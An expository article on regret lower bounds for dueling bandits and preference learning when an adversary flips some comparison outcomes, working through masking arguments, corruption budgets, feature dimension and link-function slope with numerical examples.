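# Regret lower bounds for dueling bandits and preference learning with corrupted comparisons

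## What is a dueling bandit, and what does it mean to corrupt its comparisons?

A dueling bandit is a mathematical model of learning from comparisons. In every round, a learner (an algorithm) picks two options from a fixed set and observes only which one wins, not a score for either. It has to find the best option while spending as few rounds as possible on worse ones. Theorists measure its performance by its regret, the total shortfall of the options it chose against the best one. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, where each option is an "arm" of a slot machine that pays out a number, and "dueling" refers to the comparison between two arms.

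Yue, Broder and colleagues proposed the model in 2009, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, with search engines in mind. A company installing a search engine for a new customer has several ranking functions to choose from. Users do not rate rankings on an absolute scale, but the engine can interleave two rankings and treat a click as a vote for one of them. People who compare pairs of language model outputs provide the same kind of feedback.

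Some of those votes may be dishonest. *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) was motivated by click fraud and fake reviews, and *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) by people who mislabel preferences to push a language model towards harmful content. Both papers study how much regret a learner must incur when an adversary can reverse some of the answers.

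### Three answers to a prompt

Suppose a prompt has three candidate answers, X, Y and Z. In each round the learner picks two, a judge says which is better, and the learner records the winner. The outcome is random because judges differ, but each pair has a fixed probability that one answer beats the other, which the learner does not know. Each entry in the table below is the probability that the row's answer beats the column's.

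| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Z | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

This is the preference matrix. The learner may also pick the same answer twice. The result is a coin toss that gives it no information, but a learner that is confident in X should still do this, because playing X against itself incurs no regret.

X beats each of the other arms with probability above one half, which makes it the Condorcet winner. The gap Δ of another arm is X's probability of beating it minus one half, so Y has a gap of 0.1 and Z has a gap of 0.3. An arm with a small gap is hard to tell from the best arm.

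The existence of a Condorcet winner is a fairly weak assumption, since the remaining arms may beat one another in a cycle. Yue and colleagues also assumed a full ranking of the arms and strong stochastic transitivity, under which an arm's advantage over a distant rival in the ranking is at least as large as its advantage over a nearer one. Real data can violate that condition. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) reproduces a matrix for six ranking functions from the search engine of the arXiv preprint server. The best function beats the second with probability 0.55 and the fourth with only 0.54, although the second beats the fourth. The best function is still a Condorcet winner, and its gaps range from 0.04 to 0.11, which gives some idea of how small gaps are in practice.

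A Condorcet winner does not always exist. If X usually beats Y, Y usually beats Z and Z usually beats X, no arm is favored in every match-up. Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, point to a standard web-search dataset, MSLR-WEB10k, where this happens. A Borda winner, the arm with the highest average chance of beating the others, always exists.

### From rewards to probabilities

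The preference matrix can be arbitrary, but many papers derive it from something simpler. Each arm has a hidden reward r, and a link function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)).

The function σ is increasing and satisfies σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1, so the two arms' chances of winning add up to one. If σ is the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)), this is the Bradley-Terry model. Equivalently, each arm has a positive strength and wins with probability equal to its share of the two arms' total strength. The matrix above uses strengths of 12, 8 and 3 for X, Y and Z, so X beats Y with probability 12/20 and Z with probability 12/15. The rewards are the logarithms of the strengths, about 2.48, 2.08 and 1.10. Adding the same constant to all three rewards would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between rewards.

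The slope of the link function affects how much comparisons help a learner. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 0.25, and flattens as the reward difference grows. At the difference between X and Z, the slope is 0.16. The smallest slope over all the reward differences that can occur is called κ. When κ is tiny, a large change in reward can barely move the win rate, so a learner can infer little from comparisons about how much better the winner is. For the logistic curve, κ shrinks exponentially as the range of rewards widens, and is about 0.0025 if differences can be as large as 6.

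Rewards also let a learner judge options it has never tried. In the contextual version of the problem, the learner sees a new situation each round, such as a new prompt, and each available answer has d numerical features. The reward is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights, so the learner estimates d weights instead of a separate win rate for every pair.

### Strong and weak regret

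Yue and colleagues defined two versions of regret. Strong regret adds up the gaps of both chosen arms in every round. Weak regret counts only the smaller gap, which belongs to the better of the two arms. The best arm's gap is zero. Four rounds of the example might go as follows.

| Round | Pair | Strong regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y, Z | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | X, Z | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 | 0 |
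| 3 | X, Y | 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | X, X | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Whether weak or strong regret is appropriate depends on how the options are used. *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) gives the example of a food-delivery app that suggests two restaurants. The customer loses nothing as long as one of them is the favorite, so weak regret is the right measure. Strong regret fits interleaved search results better, because every slot given to the worse ranking makes the page worse.

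A learner can keep its current favorite in one slot and use the other to test challengers. Once the favorite is the best arm, these tests add no weak regret, and Chen and Frazier's algorithm uses this to keep expected weak regret below a constant however long it runs. For K arms, the constant grows like K log K with a full ranking and like K² with only a Condorcet winner. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) reduces the K² to order K for fixed gaps, provided no two arms are exactly tied. Under strong regret, the only comparison that adds no regret is the best arm against itself, which gives no information, so every further test of a doubtful arm adds regret.

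Papers define regret differently. Komiyama and colleagues, and Saha and Gaillard (2022) in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, halve the sum of the two gaps, which would turn the 0.8 above into 0.4 and changes only constants. Chen and Frazier, like Wang and Ding, count a full point of regret for any round that is not perfect, so the same four rounds give a strong regret of 3 and a weak regret of 1. This convention changes the formulas, typically by an extra factor of 1/Δ, so its bounds cannot be compared directly with those based on gaps.

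### What a learner loses when every answer is honest

An upper bound on regret guarantees that one algorithm's regret stays below some formula on every problem in a given class. A lower bound means that for every algorithm there is a bad instance, a preference matrix on which that algorithm's regret is at least a given amount.

The order of those two phrases matters. An algorithm that always plays X against X has zero regret in the example above, but it would do terribly if Y were best. So no theorem can show that every algorithm incurs regret on every instance. A lower bound must either let the instance depend on the algorithm or exclude algorithms that do well only by luck. Komiyama and colleagues do the latter. They consider only algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T, the number of rounds, on every matrix with a Condorcet winner, and they derive a lower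 bound on such an algorithm's regret for each matrix.

The usual summary of the answer is that strong regret grows in the order of

log T/Δ, summed over the losing arms.

Ruling out an arm with gap Δ takes roughly log T/(2Δ²) comparisons with the best arm, and each comparison adds Δ to the regret. In the example, with a million rounds, Komiyama and colleagues' leading term gives about 690 comparisons of X with Y, for a regret of 69, and about 72 comparisons of X with Z, for a regret of 21 or 22. The close rival, Y, adds more regret in total, even though each comparison with it adds less.

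A learner may be able to rule out an arm with less regret by comparing it with an arm other than the winner. In one of Komiyama and colleagues' examples, the best of four arms beats each of the others with probability 0.6, while the other three beat each other in a cycle with probability 0.9. Using comparisons among those three reduces the regret of each elimination by a factor of about nine. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) use the same effect in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, where the goal is to identify the best arm rather than to keep regret low. The sum therefore has the right order when comparisons among the losing arms don't help, and it can overstate the regret when they do.

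Saha and Gaillard gave the first algorithm that reaches this order for any matrix with a Condorcet winner without an extra factor of K or 1/Δ. Their guarantee can still exceed the lower bound by a large constant factor. For the three answers over a million rounds, the guarantee is about 970 in halved units, while the leading term of the lower bound is about 45.

The logarithmic formula grows without bound as gaps shrink to zero, but actual regret does not, because a learner that confuses two nearly equal arms loses almost nothing. The worst case occurs at gaps of around √(K/T), the largest gaps that are too small to detect reliably in T rounds. A loss of that size in every round adds up to about √(KT). The regret of Saha and Gaillard's algorithm never exceeds 4√(KT) + 1, even if the preference matrix changes from round to round, and Akash and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order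 for that changing setting.

With rewards linear in d features and no corruption, the baseline regret is d√T. Di and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that both scale this way, each divided by κ and up to logarithmic factors. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) gives a lower bound of √(dT), and its better algorithm has regret of order √(dT log K) when each round offers K options drawn at random. This is consistent with a lower bound of d√T because if K grows exponentially with d, then log K is about d and the two rates agree. These papers measure regret in rewards instead of probabilities, but Saha and Gopalan show that the two measures differ only by constant factors for logistic comparisons with bounded rewards.

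### Flipping the answers

The corruption budget C is the largest number of comparisons an adversary may flip over all T rounds. Regret is still measured using the true preference matrix, so a learner that plays Z because of the flips incurs Z's true gap as regret.

A pre-action adversary must decide which results to flip before it sees which pair the learner picks that round. In Agarwal and colleagues' version, the environment draws a result for every possible pair, the adversary reverses any results it likes, and then the learner picks a pair. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) uses the same order for ordinary bandits.

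A post-action adversary, the kind Di and colleagues study, sees the chosen pair and the true outcome before deciding whether to flip it. Many papers call this the strong adversary and the pre-action one the weak adversary. These terms are unrelated to strong and weak regret.

Counting flips is a natural way to measure corruption here because a duel returns only one bit. In an ordinary bandit the reward is a number, and an adversary can change a 0.7 to a 0.6. Researchers then have to choose between adding up the sizes of the changes and counting the corrupted rounds, and the two totals can differ a great deal. In a duel the adversary can only leave the bit alone or reverse it, so every corruption has size one and the two measures coincide, as Di and colleagues note. The adversary can still produce a subtler distortion on average. If it reverses one in six of X's wins over Y, X's win rate falls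 from 60 to 50 percent and the two answers look equally good. Reversing slightly more of those wins forces regret to grow at least in proportion to C.

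## Why must regret grow in proportion to the number of flipped comparisons?

Even a learner that knows some answers are false cannot always detect and discard them, because an adversary can make the answers look exactly like uncorrupted answers to a different problem. Agarwal and colleagues used this idea, called masking, to prove that every algorithm has regret of at least a constant times C on some problem with about C flips. Their proof uses two arms and a few lines of algebra. It leaves the constants unspecified, but they are easy to work out.

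### Two worlds with the same answers

Take X and Y from the earlier example and leave out Z. In the X-world, X is the better arm and beats Y with probability 1/2 + Δ. The adversary leaves Y's wins alone and reverses each of X's wins with probability

4Δ/(1 + 2Δ).

X truly wins a share (1 + 2Δ)/2 of the comparisons, and the adversary flips a fraction 4Δ/(1 + 2Δ) of those wins. The flipped wins make up a share 2Δ of all comparisons, so X's observed win rate drops from 1/2 + Δ to 1/2 − Δ. With a gap of Δ = 0.1, the adversary reverses one in three of X's wins, and a 60 percent win rate looks like 40 percent.

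In the Y-world, Y is the better arm, X beats it with probability 1/2 − Δ, and the adversary does nothing.

While the flipping continues, the learner's observations follow the same distribution in both worlds, so no statistical test can tell the worlds apart. The learner chooses pairs using only past answers and perhaps its own random numbers, so on average it also plays any given pair the same number of times in both worlds. Its regret, however, depends on which arm is truly better.

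| Pair played | Regret in the X-world | Regret in the Y-world | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, X | 0 | 2Δ | 2Δ |
| X, Y | Δ | Δ | 2Δ |
| Y, Y | 2Δ | 0 | 2Δ |

In each round of masking, the regrets in the two worlds add up to 2Δ whatever the learner plays. Over n such rounds, the expected regrets add up to 2Δn, so at least one of them is Δn or more. The learner cannot reduce its regret later, because no round has negative regret.

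The adversary flips 2Δ comparisons per round on average, so a budget of C flips lasts about C/(2Δ) rounds. If n is set to that number, the regret is at least C/2 in one of the two worlds.

The learner's choices determine how its regret is divided between the two worlds. If it follows the answers and plays Y against itself, its regret is low in the Y-world and high in the X-world. If it treats the answers as corrupted and plays X against itself, it incurs regret in the Y-world, where every answer was honest. Playing X against Y throughout divides the regret evenly, with C/2 in each world. The adversary ignores the learner's choices, so the bound also holds for adversaries that respond to them.

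### Why the gap cancels

The size of the gap does not appear in the final bound. With a budget of 100 flips, the numbers are as follows.

| | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of X's wins reversed | 33% | 3.9% |
| Flips per round | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Rounds until the budget runs out | 500 | 5,000 |
| Sum of the two regrets per round | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Sum of the two regrets in total | 100 | 100 |
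| Regret in the worse world, at least | 50 | 50 |

When the gap between the arms is smaller, each mistake adds less regret, but the adversary also needs fewer flips per round to hide the better arm's advantage. If the gap is a tenth as large, the same number of flips can keep the learner confused for ten times as many rounds, each adding a tenth as much regret, so the total regret is unchanged.

The regret from random noise in uncorrupted comparisons grows as the gap shrinks. Over a million rounds, its leading term for two arms rises from about 69 at a gap of 0.1 to about 690 at a gap of 0.01. The masking argument adds 50 for a hundred flips, which can matter a good deal on the easier problem but is much less than the regret from noise on the harder one.

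The two sources of regret come from different bad instances, but a single lower bound can include both. If regret can be forced above A on one instance and above B on another, the worst-case regret is at least the larger of the two, which is at least (A + B)/2. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) combines three terms in the same way, for ordinary noise, flipped answers and delayed answers. Its corruption term is still linear in C and, as in the bound of Di and colleagues, also grows with the number of features.

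The cancellation depends on the adversary seeing each result before it decides whether to flip it. If it had to flip blindly, it would need to reverse each answer with probability one half to make X and Y look equal, however small the gap, and C flips would last only 2C rounds. The same argument would then give a bound of just 2ΔC, which is 2 instead of 50 for a hundred flips at a gap of 0.01. An adversary that sees the results can use all its flips to remove X's surplus wins, which are few when the gap is small.

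This result also depends on weighting regret by the gap. Under the convention used by Chen and Frazier and by Wang and Ding, any imperfect round adds a full point of regret, so the two regrets add up to at least 1 per round. Over C/(2Δ) rounds, one of them must be at least C/(4Δ). For 100 flips, that is 250 points at a gap of 0.1 and 2,500 at a gap of 0.01.

Saha and Gaillard showed that, for expected gap-weighted regret, the regret caused by corruption does not have to rise as the gap shrinks. Their algorithm's guarantee has a corruption term of 2C in halved units, or 4C when both arms' gaps count in full, whatever the size of the gap. Agarwal and colleagues had suggested that it might have to rise in the same setting, and that the two-arm proof might be too weak to show this, because the guarantee for their own algorithm, WIWR, has a factor of 1/Δ in its corruption term.

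### Making both worlds look like a coin toss

In the proof above, the adversary is active in only one world. It can do better by working in both. Whichever arm is better, it reverses that arm's wins with probability

2Δ/(1 + 2Δ),

which at a gap of 0.1 is the one win in six mentioned earlier. The learner sees a fair coin in both worlds and learns nothing from it.

This disguise takes only Δ flips per round, so the budget lasts C/Δ rounds, twice as long as before. The regrets in the two worlds still add up to 2Δ per round, or 2C in total, so at least one world now has regret of at least C. A budget of 100 flips lasts 1,000 rounds at a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds at a gap of 0.01, and at least one world has regret of at least 100 in both cases.

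No other way of making these two worlds indistinguishable gives a better constant. The uncorrupted win rates are 2Δ apart, and an average of x flips per round can move a win rate by at most x, so the average flips per round in the two worlds must add up to at least 2Δ. Splitting them evenly makes the corruption budget last as long as possible. For two arms, the unavoidable regret due to corruption therefore lies between C and Saha and Gaillard's 4C, apart from the terms that are present without corruption.

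The coin-toss version also shows that knowing the budget would not help the learner, because both worlds have the same expected number of flips. In the earlier version, a learner that knew the exact number could identify the Y-world, which has none. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* proves the same linear bound for ordinary bandits with numerical rewards, also for a known C. The proof takes one arm whose reward is always 1 and another whose reward is always 0, and swaps their rewards in a random half of the first 2C rounds.

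### Short horizons and budgets that hold on average

The argument assumes that the game lasts long enough for the adversary to spend its budget. If T is smaller than C/Δ, the masking lasts only T rounds, and the bound becomes ΔT. In general, the coin-toss version gives a regret of at least

the smaller of C and ΔT.

For example, with a gap of 0.01 and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 10, even if the adversary can flip 100 comparisons. No adversary could force much more regret than that, because even a learner that plays the worse arm against itself in every round has a regret of only 20.

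For a given horizon T, the full bound of C applies to problems with a gap of at least C/T. Gaps cannot exceed one half, so such problems exist as long as C is at most T/2. If the adversary can flip a fixed fraction of all comparisons, regret must therefore grow linearly with T, so the learner's average regret per round never goes to zero. If the flipped fraction goes to zero as T grows, Saha and Gaillard's guarantee implies that average regret does too, for fixed gaps.

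A second complication is that the adversary flips at random, so C is only the average number of flips. With an average of 100, the standard deviation is just under 10, and the adversary exceeds 100 flips in nearly half of all runs. This does not matter when comparing the bound with guarantees that depend on the actual number of flips, like those of Agarwal and colleagues, because in expectation those guarantees depend on the average number, which the masking argument controls.

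If the limit on flips is strict, the adversary can plan a shorter attack and stop if it runs out. Suppose it may never flip more than 100 answers and masks only long enough to use 50 on average. It will then run out early in fewer than one in ten million runs, and the regret bound drops from 100 to slightly under 50. With a larger budget, the adversary can leave a proportionally smaller margin, because random variation grows only with the square root of the number of flips. If the limit is 10,000, it can plan to use 9,500 on average and run out early in fewer than one in a million runs. A strict limit therefore changes the constant, but regret must still grow linearly.

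### Which losses count

If regret were computed from the corrupted answers instead of the true preferences, the coin-toss attack would appear to cause no regret, since each arm wins half of its observed comparisons.

Saha and Gaillard's bound has a corruption term linear in C, but they discuss a guarantee by Zimmert and Seldin for ordinary bandits whose corruption term grows only with the square root of C. The two results are compatible because Zimmert and Seldin bound the regret on the corrupted rewards, and converting this into regret on the true rewards can add a term linear in C.

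*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* also considers algorithms designed for fully adversarial rewards. Their regret on the corrupted rewards is of order √T however many rounds the adversary corrupts, because large gains in the corrupted rounds offset equally large losses in the honest ones. The paper argues that those gains should not count when the corruption comes from click fraud or fake reviews, because pleasing fraudsters does not make up for failing customers. If only the honest rounds count, the linear lower bound holds again.

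Weak regret, which counts only the regret of the better of the two chosen arms, is an exception when there are just two arms. The learner can play X against Y in every round, and because one of them is the best arm, weak regret is zero even if the adversary flips every answer. The learner still can't tell the two worlds apart, but it doesn't need to. Masking can force a loss only if every possible choice is bad in at least one of the worlds.

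Three arms are enough for this to happen. Suppose that one of X, Y and Z beats each of the others with probability 1/2 + Δ, the two losing arms are evenly matched, and the learner does not know which arm is the winner. The adversary reverses enough of the winner's victories to make all three arms appear evenly matched. Any pair the learner plays leaves out at least one arm, and if that arm is the winner, the round has a weak regret of Δ. Summed over the three possible winners, the weak regret is therefore at least Δ per round.

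The adversary now has to hide the winner's advantage over two rivals. This takes 2Δ flips per round if it prepares both results before the learner picks a pair and both count towards the budget. The budget then lasts C/(2Δ) rounds. The three weak regrets add up to at least C/2, so one of them is at least C/6, or about 17 for a budget of 100 flips. As before, the gap Δ cancels out of the bound.

The constant is smaller for weak regret than for strong regret, but the difference between honest and corrupted answers is sharper. *On Weak Regret Analysis for Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Carpentier and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for K arms whose weak regret without corruption stays below a constant times K/Δ regardless of T, where Δ is the winner's smallest gap. The paper also proves that this order is the best possible on some problems. But with three or more arms, an adversary whose budget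 grows with T can make weak regret grow without limit.

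## How does the cost grow with the number of options or features?

With only two arms, an adversary with C flips can force a regret of about C. More arms make its job easier, because the learner has to search all of them while the adversary only has to hide the best one. Di and colleagues worked out the effect in the contextual model, where each option has d numerical features. They proved that every algorithm has, on some problem, a regret of at least a constant times

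(d√T + dC)/κ.

The d√T/κ term comes from the ordinary randomness of the answers, and the dC/κ term comes from the C answers flipped by a post-action adversary. Here κ is the smallest slope of the link function. Since both terms contain the factor d/κ, the flip term is larger than the noise term once C exceeds √T, ignoring constants. Over a million rounds, that threshold is 1,000 flips, or one comparison in a thousand.

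The model assumes that each option's feature vector has length at most 1 (the squares of its d numbers add up to at most 1) and that the vector of unknown reward weights has length at most B. Regret here is a shortfall in reward, not in win probability.

### One hidden winner among d arms

The corruption half of the proof adapts an argument for ordinary bandits from *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020). The proof uses d arms, each with a feature that no other arm shares, and d possible worlds. In world i, arm i has a reward of 1/4 and every other arm has a reward of 0. Under the linear link function, an arm's chance of winning is one half plus its reward minus its opponent's. The best arm therefore beats each of the others 75 percent of the time, and the others are evenly matched with each other.

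The adversary knows which world it is in. Whenever the learner compares the best arm with another, the adversary replaces the answer with a fair coin toss. It leaves all other comparisons alone because they are already fair coin tosses. It stops once the best arm has taken part in C comparisons, so it never exceeds its budget. Until then, the learner sees only fair coin tosses for every pair in every world.

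Each round compares two arms, so after Cd/4 rounds the arms have made Cd/2 appearances in total. At most d/2 arms can have appeared C or more times, so at least half of the arms have taken part in fewer than C comparisons. The learner cannot tell from its observations whether one of these arms is the best.

With eight arms and a corruption budget of 100, a learner has filled 400 slots after 200 rounds, two per round. However these are divided, at least four arms have filled fewer than 100 slots each. If the best arm is one of them, more than 300 slots went to arms that fall short of it by 1/4, so the regret is more than 75. Choosing at random can make it unpredictable which arms are neglected, but at least one particular arm still fills fewer than 100 slots with probability at least one half. If that arm is the best, the expected regret is more than 37.

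That is less than the 100 that the same budget forced with two arms, because this adversary uses one unit of its budget on every coin toss, even though half of the tosses agree with the true answer. Reversing one in three of the best arm's wins would hide that arm just as well and use only a quarter of a unit per comparison on average.

A more economical adversary gives a better constant, if C is again the average number of flips. Over n rounds the learner fills 2n slots, so at least one arm fills no more than 2n/d of them on average. If the best arm wins with probability 1/2 + Δ, hiding that arm takes at most 2nΔ/d flips, and C flips are enough for n = Cd/(2Δ) rounds. All the other slots add Δ each, which comes to a regret of at least

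C(d − 1).

For two arms, the gap again cancels and this equals C. The numbers below are for 100 flips and a gap of 1/4.

| Arms | Rounds until the budget runs out | Regret in the worst world, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 100 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 700 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 4,900 |

The corruption budget lasts longer with more arms because the adversary uses none of it in rounds when the best arm is absent. A learner that explores 50 arms evenly includes the best one in about one round in 25. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) describes such an adversary as one that plans a corruption for every action but carries out only the one for the chosen action. A pre-action adversary cannot save its flips this way, which is why Saha and Gaillard's guarantee of 4C can hold for any number of arms.

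Ordinary bandits show the same growth. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves a lower bound of order KC for K arms and a post-action attacker, provided the game lasts more than KC rounds. It also gives algorithms that match this bound.

### Options or features?

The construction has exactly as many options as features, so it cannot show which of the two numbers matters. The upper bounds show that it is the number of features, d. Di and colleagues' algorithm RCDB, which must be given C, has regret of order (d√T + dC)/κ up to logarithmic factors, however many options there are. If ten thousand candidate answers are described by eight features, d is eight, and every comparison gives the learner information about weights that all ten thousand answers share.

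The hidden-winner problem is hard because its arms share no features. A learner without features faces the same difficulty, since each of its K arms is effectively a separate feature, and the regret from flipped comparisons grows with K.

The number of options can still affect the noise term. For ordinary linear bandits, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) gives an algorithm with regret of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithmic factors, even if an adversary also changes the true rewards from round to round. Having few options shrinks only the first term. With about d options, the second term therefore starts to dominate at around √(T/d) flips, up to logarithmic factors, instead of √T. For eight features and a million rounds, that is about 350 flips instead of 1,000.

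### Too little information about d signs

The d√T part of the lower bound involves no adversary. Each of the d weights is either +s or −s, for some small number s, and the learner does not know the signs. The learner may play any feature vector of length at most 1. In the best vector, every entry has size 1/√d and the same sign as its corresponding weight, which earns a reward of s√d. To find this vector, the learner has to get all d signs right.

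Each comparison gives little information about the sign of any one weight. If the two chosen arms differ by u in one position, flipping the sign of that position's weight changes the win probability by 2su, and detecting a change of that size takes on the order of 1/(su)² comparisons. The learner therefore needs the sum of u² over all its comparisons to reach about 1/s².

The learner cannot do this in every position because the arms' length is limited. The squared entries of the two arms add up to at most 2 in each round, or 2T over the whole game, which averages to at most 2T/d for each of the d positions. The sum of u² in a position is at most twice the sum of the squared entries there, so it averages at most 4T/d. If 1/s² is well above T/d, the sum in a typical position is too small for the learner to determine the sign. The learner can concentrate on a few positions and learn those signs,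 but then it learns even less about the others.

Di and colleagues set s to a twentieth of √(d/T), which is small enough that many signs remain uncertain. The learner then misses a constant fraction of the best reward, s√d, in both slots of every round. Over T rounds, the loss adds up to a constant multiple of T · √(d/T) · √d = d√T.

With eight features and a million rounds, each weight is about 0.00014 and the best arm's reward is only 0.0004. A learner that earns nothing would have a regret of 800. As with the √(KT) bound, the worst case is the largest difference that is too small to detect reliably.

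### What a flat link function adds

So far the straight line has had a slope of 1, so differences in reward and in win probability were the same. Now give it a slope of κ. An arm whose reward is higher by g wins with probability 1/2 + κg, and turning the comparison into a coin toss takes κg flips on average. A budget of C flips therefore hides

C/(κg) comparisons, each costing about g,

for a total of C/κ. The reward difference g cancels, but κ remains.

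Suppose κ is 0.01 and the adversary's budget C is 100 flips. An arm that is better by one unit of reward wins only 51 percent of its comparisons, so the adversary can hide its advantage for 10,000 comparisons, each adding one unit of regret. If the arm is better by 0.1, the adversary can hide the advantage for 100,000 comparisons, each adding 0.1. The total regret is 10,000 in both cases. With d arms, the bound becomes C(d − 1)/κ, or 70,000 for eight arms.

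Di and colleagues get the factor 1/κ in a different way. They start with the hard problems for slope 1, divide every feature vector by κ, and flatten the line to slope κ. This makes rewards 1/κ times as large, but the flatter line keeps every win probability the same. The learner therefore faces the same problem as before, except that each mistake adds 1/κ times as much regret.

This step breaks the paper's limit on feature length. Some of the original vectors have length 1, so the corresponding new ones have length 1/κ, or 100 when κ is 0.01, but the model allows at most 1. The upper bound for RCDB relies on that limit, so a lower bound for longer vectors does not by itself show that RCDB is close to optimal.

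The theorem's condition on T is also too weak when κ is small. It requires T to be at least dC and at least 4d²/25, regardless of κ. With eight features and 100 flips, 800 rounds satisfy it. If features and weights both have length at most 1, two rewards can differ by at most 2, so regret is at most 4 per round, or 3,200 in total. The claimed lower bound is a constant times 800/κ, which exceeds 3,200 when κ is small enough.

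We can fix both problems by keeping the short feature vectors and letting the game last longer. The calculation with g above already does this for the corruption term, and it needs on the order of dC/κ rounds if rewards can differ by about one unit. For the noise term, the weights can be 1/κ times as large before the learner can detect their signs, which gives d√T/κ once T is at least of order d²/κ². The rate (d√T + dC)/κ is therefore correct for long enough games, even with the limit on features.

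For a linear link function, though, the factor 1/κ comes only from the units of regret. Measuring regret in win probabilities instead of rewards would multiply every term by κ, giving a bound of d√T + dC.

### Does the logistic curve have the same penalty?

Di and colleagues' matching lower bound uses a link function constructed to be linear, with slope κ, over all reward differences that occur. It does not cover the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, which is flat only when one arm is much better than the other. In their results for the logistic curve, the factor 1/κ in the corruption term appears only in upper bounds.

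The hidden-winner argument still works with the logistic curve, but it gives a much smaller factor. If the best arm's reward is higher by g, hiding one comparison takes σ(g) − 1/2 flips, so each flip hides g/(σ(g) − 1/2) units of regret. The table compares this with 1/κ when g is the largest possible reward difference.

| Reward difference g | Best arm's win rate | Regret hidden per flip | 1/κ |
|---|---|---|---|
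| 1 | 73.1% | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 6.6 | 22 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 12 | 405 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20 | 22,000 |

The regret hidden per flip grows roughly in proportion to g, because hiding a comparison takes at most half a flip on average. But 1/κ grows exponentially, so the regret this construction forces per flip is far smaller than 1/κ when rewards vary widely. A better construction might force more regret.

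Di and colleagues' second algorithm, RCDB-S, is designed for the logistic curve and removes 1/κ from the √T term, but its corruption term is still of order dBC/κ. They explain that a post-action adversary can wait for comparisons where the curve is nearly flat, where a few flips can hide a large difference in reward. An arm whose reward is higher by 6 wins 99.75 percent of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 7 wins 99.91 percent, so reversing about one in 600 of the second arm's wins makes it look like the first.

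That explains why the analysis produces a factor of 1/κ, but it doesn't prove that every algorithm's regret must include it. A learner that mistakes a lead of 7 for a lead of 6 still identifies the better arm. To make the learner unsure which arm is better, the adversary has to move the win rate to one half, where the curve is steep and the same number of flips distorts the estimated lead much less. However, a learner with shared features estimates all its weights together, so a distorted estimate from a lopsided comparison could mislead it about other pairs.

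A closely related problem is also open. Kim, Lee and Yun (2026), in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits*, study bandits in which the learner plays one arm at a time and, in the logistic case, sees a success or a failure. They measure regret in success probabilities. Their lower bound for corruption is of order dC, while their algorithm's upper bound is of order dC/κ when κ is small.

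They also show that their algorithm incurs regret of order C/κ on a problem with two arms. One arm succeeds half the time and the other almost never, say once in 400 plays. The adversary erases the bad arm's rare successes, so 100 flips are enough for about 40,000 plays. The algorithm keeps playing the bad arm even though it sees only failures. These failures push its estimate into the flat part of the curve, where it treats each further failure as nearly uninformative. It therefore never becomes confident enough to rule the arm out, and it favors arms that might still turn out to be good.

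Such a loss is avoidable in this particular problem. A learner that knew the budget was 100 could count failures and drop the arm after 300 in a row. An arm as good as a fair coin would almost certainly have succeeded more than 100 times by then, and the adversary could erase at most 100 of those successes. Counting does not extend easily to many arms with shared features, however, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can achieve dC in general.

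Newer upper bounds for preference learning still have the factor. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that optimizes the average of the worst share α of its outcomes. The corruption term is dC/(κα), so optimizing for the worst tenth of outcomes makes it ten times as large, on top of the factor 1/κ.

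## Do the adversary's timing, the counting of flips and the meaning of "best" change the bound?

Papers on bandits with K arms report corruption terms of order C, KC and K²C/Δ. With ten arms, a gap of 0.1 and 100 flips, these come to 100, 1,000 and 100,000, ignoring constants. The results are consistent with each other. Some papers count flips that the learner never sees toward C, and others do not. Some of the larger terms also come from one algorithm and its analysis, and later algorithms avoid them.

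### What a pre-action adversary pays for

Suppose one of ten arms beats each of the other nine with probability 0.6, and the other nine are evenly matched. To make all ten look equal, the adversary must flip, on average, one in ten of the comparisons between the winner and a rival. The learner then sees only fair coin tosses, so suppose it picks two different arms at random in every round. The winner is in 9 of the 45 possible pairs, or one in five. A round adds 0.1 to the regret if it includes the winner and 0.2 otherwise, for an average of 0.18.

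A post-action adversary needs to act only when the comparison includes the winner. It uses 0.02 flips per round on average, so a budget of 100 lasts 5,000 rounds. The regret is 900, which equals the C(K − 1) from the hidden-winner argument.

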